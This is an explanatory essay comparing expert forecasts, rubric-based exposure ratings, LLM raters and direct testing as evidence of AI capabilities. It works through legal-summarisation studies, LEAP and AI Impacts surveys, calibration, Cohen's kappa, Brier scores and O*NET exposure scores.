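# Expert judgment versus measured performance as evidence about what AI can do

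## Four ways to find out what an AI system can do

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a letter, fixing a bug in a program or summarising a court ruling. Governments, employers and AI companies make decisions that depend on capabilities, and they have four main ways to learn about them. They can survey experts. They can ask people to rate tasks against a rubric, a set of written rules for sorting tasks into categories. They can have a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learns from huge amounts of text) rate the tasks against the same rubric. Or they can test the system directly by having it attempt the task and having a person or a program score the result.

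Testing is the only one of the four methods in which the system does any of the work in question. This is often a decisive advantage, but tests are slow and expensive, they cover a small part of what people do for a living, and nobody can test a system that does not exist yet.

### What a capability claim has to state

"AI can summarise court rulings" is an ordinary enough sentence, and nobody could check it. It leaves open which system, which rulings and how good the summary has to be. A usable claim has four parts: the task, the conditions, the standard of success and the rate of success. Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025), in *CASESUMM*, tried several models on US Supreme Court opinions, and their results support a much more useful sentence:

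After extra training on the US Supreme Court's official summaries, the small open model Mistral 7b can summarize a majority opinion from its full text. A law student who has read the opinion finds no factual error in about four out of five of these summaries.

The task is to summarise a majority opinion. The conditions are the full text, the particular model and the extra training. The standard is that a law student finds no factual error, and the rate is four in five. This result does not cover clarity, trial courts or any other model. Because the rate rests on 57 readings of 33 cases, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

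What an AI system can do can depend on the task and the conditions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Factual correctness averaged 72% across the models, but accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. The claim that those models "can handle legal documents" would have been roughly true for factual questions but false for legal reasoning. Conditions matter too. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), small models' summaries of 25 Icelandic court rulings scored well below human summaries, especially on legal accuracy.

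The raters in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) used a seven-point scale to rate how well a summary covers the key facts of a case. A 5 allows a few omissions, while a 7 requires every major fact. Whether a system that always earns a 5 counts as able to summarise rulings therefore depends on the standard the court sets.

People most often leave out the success rate when they describe what an AI system can do. A demonstration shows that a system succeeded once, but the same system might fail nine times in ten. It is just as easy to conclude too much from one failure. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a model may fail a single item because the wording was ambiguous or the scoring program misread its answer, so capability is better understood as a stable pattern over many similar items. Some measures include a success rate by definition.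 A time horizon, for instance, is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### One ruling, four kinds of evidence

Suppose a court wants to know whether an AI system could summarise its rulings, a job it now gives to a law clerk.

It could survey experts. If it asks them about the future, their answers are forecasts, such as the year when AI summaries will match a clerk's, or the probability that they will by a given year. If it asks about the present, the answers are more like grades. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* describes an exercise of the second kind. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, worked with 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists to build five-level scales of AI ability. Summarising information is at level 3 on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, and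 AI had reached that level. The court would learn that AI can summarise information in general, but nothing about summarising rulings or about errors. The OECD also finalised its ratings in November 2024, so they describe systems that are now two years old.

Hand ratings usually start from a list of job tasks. O*NET OnLine, an American database of occupations, has a *Judicial Law Clerks* page with one-line entries such as "Draft or proofread judicial opinions, decisions, or citations." A rater reads a line like that and picks a category without testing a model on the task. Under the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the rater judges whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. Summarising a medium-length document counts as directly "exposed", but summarising one of more than 2,000 words counts as exposed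 only with additional software, a limit that reflected the models of the day. Supreme Court opinions average 2,612 words by Heddaya and colleagues' count, so summarising a typical one falls into the additional-software category.

A language model can cheaply apply the same rubric to thousands of tasks, and it also produces a category or a score. The choice of model affects the results. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,100 combinations of task and occupation to nine models. The models ranked jobs in fairly similar order, but the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

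Another way is to test the system. Heddaya and colleagues paid second- and third-year law students to read Supreme Court opinions along with five summaries of each. Two summaries came from AI models and three from people, including the Supreme Court's official summary, and the students did not know which was which. They ranked the summaries on coverage, concision, clarity and legal style, and counted the false statements. GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 model that newer systems far outperform, often ranked above the official summaries on everything except factual accuracy. Of the four results, this is the only one in which the court could look up a specific mistake. For example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected a state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol, when it had assumed for the sake of argument that the interest was valid.

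A test result also depends on how hard the testers tried to get the system's best performance. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and it includes prompts, tools, time and extra training. Heddaya and colleagues, for example, tuned GPT-4 Turbo's prompt on ten opinions before the comparison began. In *GDPval*, a test of office work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Without any change to the model, a prompt telling it to check its own work, partly by looking at the rendered pages, removed the squares entirely and raised the rate at which human graders preferred its work by five percentage points. A low score after weak elicitation may therefore mean that the system can't do the task, or that the testers didn't get its best performance. For this reason, METR, an organisation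 that tests advanced AI systems, says its elicitation guidance aims to approximate an agent's full potential.

Scores also need a baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same task. In February 2025, Vals AI's *Industry Reports* compared four legal AI products on summarising 20 documents, with 197 requirements for what the summaries had to contain. The products met between 58.9% and 77.2% of them, while the lawyers who did the same work met 50.3%. Without the lawyers' result, the products' scores would look mediocre.

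For that baseline, an outsourcing firm recruited "average" independent lawyers, who received the assignments as ordinary client work and did not know they were part of a study. They had the same instructions as the AI tools and two weeks to reply. This design is good for finding out what a client would actually get, but not what the best lawyers can do. The gap was narrower in a follow-up on legal research, where the AI tools scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

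### Now, later, and in use

Arguments about AI capabilities often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions: what a system can do now, what AI will be able to do by some date, or what happens when people use it. Good evidence on one question can be nearly useless for answering the others.

Tests show what a system can do now, and strictly speaking only for the version that the testers ran, while forecasts concern the future. Exposure ratings fall between the two, because a rater who marks a task as exposed "with additional software" is imagining a product that may not exist. Eloundou and colleagues state that they do not predict when such systems will arrive or when anyone will adopt them, though their percentages are easy to misread as predictions.

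Measuring an AI system's effects in use requires a different kind of study. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to one of three groups. The first got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, they resolved 6.3% more than the average district, with no rise in appeals. The specific training also raised use of the tool fourfold compared with the general course. Testing JudgeGPT's summaries could not have predicted this difference in use, because both groups had the same tool, and the 6.3% figure does not measure how accurate the summaries are.

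Even a trial like this leaves out a lot. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the justice system and found many on efficiency and task performance, but no study of what happened to an individual whose case went through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting.

### Calibration, agreement and construct validity

Each kind of evidence has its own way of going wrong, and there is a standard check for each.

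For forecasts the check is calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted things happen. Suppose someone makes 60 predictions:

- 20 predictions at 10%, of which 2 come true
- 20 predictions at 50%, of which 10 come true
- 20 predictions at 90%, of which 13 come true

The forecaster is well calibrated at 10% and 50% but overconfident at 90%, where only 65% of predictions came true. Checking calibration takes many predictions that have already come due, so it can't be done for a single forecast about one distant year. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. One who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and says "30%" every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

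For ratings, the usual check is whether two raters agree. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they give the same answer, and it can mislead badly. Eloundou and colleagues report that people and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of labels for direct exposure. The people marked about 15% of tasks as exposed and GPT-4 about 14%. Scaled to 1,000 tasks, those figures imply roughly this:

| | GPT-4: exposed | GPT-4: not exposed | Total |
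|---|---|---|---|
| **People: exposed** | 49 | 101 | 150 |
| **People: not exposed** | 91 | 759 | 850 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the agreement between people and GPT-4 is on tasks that both marked as not exposed. GPT-4 marked only 49 of the 150 tasks that people marked as exposed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if each handed out labels at random while keeping to their usual proportions. Here they would both say "exposed" 0.15 × 0.14 of the time and both say "not exposed" 0.85 × 0.86 of the time, which adds up to about 75%. The formula is

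κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives (0.808 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When the same raters' labels also count tasks that need additional software, raw agreement hardly moves, at 82.1%. But now people mark 47% of tasks and GPT-4 marks 56%, chance agreement drops to about 50%, and kappa rises to about 0.64. So two almost identical percentages describe a weak match and a fairly good one. The same caution applies to a figure such as the 72.3% to 77.2% agreement among three AI graders in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which is hard to interpret without knowing how often each grader favoured the AI's work.

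Raters can also agree and all be wrong. Henseke and colleagues concede that their comparison of nine models cannot detect a bias that all nine share. Ultimately, a measure needs construct validity, which means that it captures the thing it is named after. *CASESUMM* contains a clear failure of construct validity. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, a program that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Here ROUGE measured resemblance to the official summary, which the retrained Mistral model had learned to imitate. Mistral came out ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on most of the automatic scores, but the law students found the most factual errors in Mistral's summaries. ROUGE scores correlated somewhat with the students' rankings for coverage (0.54 to 0.57) and essentially not at all with their rankings for clarity.

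*Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles on tests of language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when a test has low construct validity, meaning that it poorly measures what it is meant to measure. Other measures can also be misread. Readers often assume that a job "exposed" to AI is at risk, but Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

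### Capability thresholds

All of this matters most when a safety decision depends on the answer. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said it will require stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around a model. To proceed without those safeguards, a developer has to show, with enough confidence to act on, that the system falls below the threshold. Weak elicitation is dangerous here because it makes a system look safer than it is. METR has outlined research on how large a safety margin evaluators should add to allow for improvements made after the test. When there is no human baseline, evaluators tend to rely on expert judgment instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who do this to explain why they did not compare the model with people, how they obtained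 the experts' judgments, and why those judgments are a valid basis for assessing the model's results.

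## Surveying experts

People usually ask experts about future AI. A survey's result depends on whom the organisers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the replies. Its accuracy becomes clear only later, when someone compares it with what happened.

### Whom to ask

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues, up from two, and had around four times as many participants as the 2022 survey. Participants in this large sample know how AI systems work, but skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it.

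The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate predictions, chose its experts by hand. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, called LEAP, whose 339 members answer a new set of questions every month. The organisers wanted the people a government would consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. A sample of the public answers the same questions. So does a group of superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

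The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected much less. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median member of the public predicted that AI would score 50% by 2030, while the median expert predicted 75%.

Volunteers can differ much more. For a survey about AI progress in 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, the combined forecast for the same milestone was 2047. News between the two surveys may explain some of the 17-year gap, but people who sign up to forecast AI progress probably expect more of it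 to begin with. A milder form of this problem affects surveys of researchers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their own field.

Some experts also have an interest in the outcome. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may favour the view that suits their employer, or they may know more, since they see models before release. We can't tell from 25 interviews which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to surveys that a developer runs among its own staff.

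A forecast can be useful even if the forecaster has an interest in the outcome. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who sits on the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. A listener who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. Superforecasters, who had less to gain, underestimated progress the most, along with the public.

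Organisers can now ask AI systems as well. In February 2026 the forecasting company Good Judgment was still objecting, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, to a summary that called its superforecasters "bullish" about AI's chances of beating them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to learn how well this carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if some other event came first.

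### How to word the question

AI Impacts has asked about the automation of all human work in two ways. One version asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation on the same terms. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be the later of the two. In both surveys it was later by decades. *Thousand Authors*, a set of university slides about the survey, lists these years for a 50% chance:

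| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

No consistent belief about AI could produce a 69-year gap in that direction, so the wording must have caused it. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a surgeon or a bus driver, and all the obstacles to replacing one. Writers can therefore make full automation sound close by quoting 2047 or remote by quoting 2116, and either way they will be quoting the survey correctly.

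A subtler choice is how to ask for a probability. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that can do every task. It asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with firm and consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both versions, but few people have beliefs that firm about the 2060s, so the numbers in the question can influence their answers.

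LEAP had a different wording problem. Its organisers described three possible worlds for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one, when the time came, as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" and 77% "slow" would answer 23% while thinking that rapid progress had no chance of being the panel's verdict. After readers pointed out the mistake, the organisers corrected the report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

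A headline can easily leave out the conditions attached to a survey result. The eighth wave of LEAP, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when they would agree, if that happens, was 2050.

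So 2050 is the halfway point only among the futures in which AGI arrives this century, which have a combined probability of 80%. The overall chance of arrival reaches 50% when the chance within those futures reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put that chance at 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

### How to combine the answers

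In 2023, AI Impacts had 1,714 responses to its question about every task. Each response gave three points, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 60% within 40 years. The analysts fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047.

Taking the median instead of the mean can give a very different result. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. The 90% estimate raises the mean considerably, but the median would still be 10% if that researcher had said 11%. A reader who sees only the mean or the median can't tell that the group is split.

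In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the survey data and was much more confident about the value of showing the range of responses than about switching from means to medians. He also merged the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range represents the respondents' beliefs more faithfully than a single date would.

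A wide range of forecasts can mean that each expert is unsure, or that each is fairly sure but they disagree. Across the first three waves of the LEAP panel, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and 51% to disagreement between experts. One question asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, of which people had solved only one. The median forecast was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

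### How to score a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and anyone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and other threats. One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters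 had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Treated as single forecasts, those probabilities score as follows:

- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955
- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

If AI had not reached gold by then, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007. A forecast of very low probability receives almost no penalty if the event does not happen and nearly the maximum penalty if it does.

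Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 10% instead raises the expected score to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse.

Scoring forecasts by squared error also helps explain why groups do well. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, while their averaged forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. Combining forecasts cancels errors in different directions, so it does little for a group in which nearly everyone is too low.

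Many questions about AI have numerical answers, such as a test score. For these, LEAP panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. If a panellist is well calibrated, the true value should fall between those two percentiles about half the time.

### The track record

The oldest forecasts are from 2016, when AI Impacts asked researchers how soon AI would reach a list of narrower milestones. Patrick Levermore scored the forecasts in 2023 and judged them roughly right overall. The experts had expected about nine of the milestones by then, and ten had happened.

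The 2022 tournament went worse. Besides the olympiad, it covered three benchmarks, which are standard tests that let people compare AI systems. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to the results AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
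| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, superforecasters by more than experts. The four results are less independent than they look, because they all followed from language models improving faster than people expected. The experts' lead also did not extend beyond AI. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate.

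The volunteers in the 2025 survey did much better on benchmarks, at a range of one year. Epoch AI gives these figures:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
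| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five median forecasts were almost exact, and the one for software problems was slightly too high. The least accurate was the Cybench forecast, which was 20 points too low. Some of the best-known believers in fast progress instead predicted too much. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, did worst on RE-Bench, where he predicted more progress than there was.

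The first LEAP forecasts to come due were mostly too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 23% by the same date, also well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year early.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd notes that when AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, their median date for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. He says AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

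Some forecasts have looked outdated within weeks. In its eighth survey wave, LEAP asked experts what time horizon AI would reach on software tasks by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while panellists were still answering, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

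Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR and came third among the 421 volunteers of 2025, had a similar experience with the more usual 50% time horizon. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

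The evidence behind that change of mind was imprecise because METR had few very long tasks left that could separate the best models. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. This is above Cotra's January median but within the January range, and far below 100 hours. Because METR changed the tasks, nobody can be certain which of the two forecasts was better. A forecast of a measurement can fail because AI progressed differently than expected or because the test changed, and by late 2026 both were happening.

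### Why forecasts fall behind

Experts often have an outdated impression of what AI can do. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or increase roughly tenfold in a year. An expert whose impression comes from models released a year ago could therefore underestimate current time horizons by a factor of ten before making any prediction.

Survey organisers can add to the problem through the reference figures they supply. In the 2025 survey, some volunteers based their SWE-Bench forecasts on a best score of 55%, although OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 71.7%. The organisers didn't update the reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened. LEAP told its panellists that people used generative AI in 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the same source implied about 4.1%.

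Experts also neglect trends. Many of the volunteers who explained their low Cybench forecasts wrote that the test looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from existing scores. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Todd describes a more technical version of the mistake. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark on which AI barely scores can be much closer to solved than it looks.

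Extending the trend is a good habit, but it would not have prevented every error. The 2025 volunteers predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Revenue also grew about 4.8 times, faster than the "2–3× per year" that many volunteers assumed. Epoch AI calculates that the correct starting figure and threefold growth would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

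Cotra used the trend in January, and adjusted it upwards in case it was speeding up. So did the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters were among the most bullish. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the latest estimate of how much AI is accelerating its own development "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put only a 50% chance on that happening before 2029.

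### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment has to be regular, so that the same signs point to the same outcomes, and the expert has to learn those signs through long practice with prompt feedback. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, even when they feel confident.

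Someone who works with an AI model every day has fairly good conditions for learning to judge what it can do with familiar work, because the model behaves consistently and feedback arrives within minutes. That consistency lasts only until the next model comes out, however, and in experiments even experienced programmers have misjudged how much AI helped them.

One-year benchmark forecasts partly meet the conditions. The trends are fairly regular, but Todd points out that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace of 2024 would last. Feedback comes once a year, or within weeks if results quickly prove a forecast wrong. A panel such as LEAP gives forecasters a chance to learn by repeatedly asking the same people questions about specific dates. It has already led some of them to change their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and especially superforecasters raised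 their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040.

Long-range forecasts fail both conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers LEAP's ninth wave, in which experts put the chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 at 62% and superforecasters put it at 70%. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, which was about benefits such as longer lives. Nobody has ever had feedback on forecasts of this kind, and a good short-term record is no substitute. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Surveys like these can show what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but they can't show that those people are right.

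Judging expert forecasts only by benchmarks may understate their accuracy, because experts seem to do better on slow-moving effects in the real world. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But a forecast that things would stay the same would also have been right. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that assumed no change, partly because so many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

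Forecasts about things other than benchmarks have also been badly wrong, in both directions. The 2025 volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. In the tournament, the median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, sixty times the actual amount. Both forecasts overestimated change, whereas forecasts of AI revenue were far too low. A government that wants to know whether AI is about to disrupt the job market would need experts who can predict a change, and correct forecasts of no change are poor evidence that they can.

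## Rating tasks by hand against a rubric

Governments concerned about AI's effect on jobs often use exposure scores, which don't require waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. A rater judges how much AI could help with each task on a list, then adds up the judgments for each occupation. The scores look like measurements, but nobody runs an AI system to produce them.

Researchers used expert ratings to study automation before ChatGPT. For *The future of employment* (2017), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label the occupations whose potential for automation they felt surest about, then used a statistical model to estimate the rest. Those experts labelled whole occupations, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated individual tasks and built occupation scores from those ratings. Jobs that scored higher on Frey and Osborne's measure scored slightly lower for exposure to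 language models, with other measures held constant.

### The rubric

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, along with 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader descriptions that several jobs can share. The rubric asks raters to imagine a worker of average skill who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. They then choose a label:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
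|---|---|---|
| No exposure (E0) | The model can't halve the time the task takes at equal quality | Cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection |
| Direct exposure (E1) | The model alone can halve the time at equal quality | Translating a text |
| Exposure with added software (E2) | The model alone can't halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that could | Searching an organisation's own documents |

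Raters had a separate label for tasks that needed image tools, but Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in their analysis. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers call the 50% cut-off somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters would find it easy to interpret, and set it fairly high because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of the estimates.

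The labels do not rank tasks by difficulty. The rubric gives a computer scientist's task, "Apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology", as an example of direct exposure. The stated reason is that a model can learn the theory in training and the principles fit into a text prompt, which was a generous view of the models of early 2023. But booking a restaurant table needs added software, because booking websites already exist and a language model adds little until someone connects it to one.

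### From labels to a score

Suppose an occupation has N tasks, of which D are directly exposed and S are exposed only with added software. Eloundou and colleagues calculate three scores:

α = D / N

β = (D + 0.5 × S) / N

ζ = (D + S) / N

Alpha (α) is meant as a lower bound and zeta (ζ) as an upper bound. Beta (β) gives half credit to tasks that need added software, because somebody has to invest in building and installing it.

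Take an occupation with 20 tasks, 5 of them directly exposed, 8 exposed with added software and 7 not exposed:

- α = 5 / 20 = 0.25
- β = (5 + 4) / 20 = 0.45
- ζ = (5 + 8) / 20 = 0.65

Most of the published occupation scores also count O*NET's "core" tasks twice as heavily as its "supplemental" ones. If the five directly exposed tasks were all supplemental and the other fifteen were core, α would drop to 5/35, or 0.14. This weighting is still crude. Eloundou and colleagues admit that ignoring how important each task is to a job produces some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, presumably because their paperwork gets too much weight relative to cutting hair.

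### What the 80% and 19% figures mean

The most quoted findings are that around 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. These descriptions are loose because both figures use β, which counts a task as half exposed if it needs added software. A job with 20 tasks would have a β of 0.5 if all of them needed added software, and 0.1 if four did and the rest were not exposed.

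The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed depends heavily on how exposure is scored. In the human ratings, it is 3% if only direct exposure counts and 49% if tasks that need added software count in full. The gap comes from software that did not exist at the time, so the raters had to imagine it. The 19% figure falls in between because Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that need added software a weight of one half, which they did not derive from any test.

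Neither headline figure measures the share of jobs that AI will eliminate or the share of work that it can do alone. Nor does either measure a share of working time, because each task is one line on the list, whether it takes up most of the week or comes up twice a year.

### Who did the rating

Eloundou and three co-authors labelled the activities that clearly required physical work or dexterity. Contractors who had already reviewed the output of GPT models for OpenAI labelled the remaining activities and some of the tasks. The contractors were familiar with language models but came from a narrow range of occupations. The authors concede that good labels would require people who do each job or at least know it in depth.

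The raters also had very little information about each activity, and usually did not know which occupations it belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for instance, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails order confirmations, so any single label will be wrong for one of them. Professionals who grade finished AI work, as in GDPval, can at least see the work they are judging.

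Eloundou and colleagues report that their human raters and GPT-4, which applied nearly the same rubric, chose the same one of three labels about 66% of the time. They don't report how often the human raters agreed with one another. This is a serious omission, because without that figure readers can't tell whether 66% is a poor result or about as good as two people would manage.

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) also gives some idea of how much careful people disagree about O*NET tasks. Four people scored the same 200 tasks, drawn at random from the full list, without seeing job titles or one another's answers. The rubric, which was not about AI, distinguished producing something, such as drafting a report, from judging something, such as auditing one. Scores ran from 0 for pure judging to 100 for pure producing.

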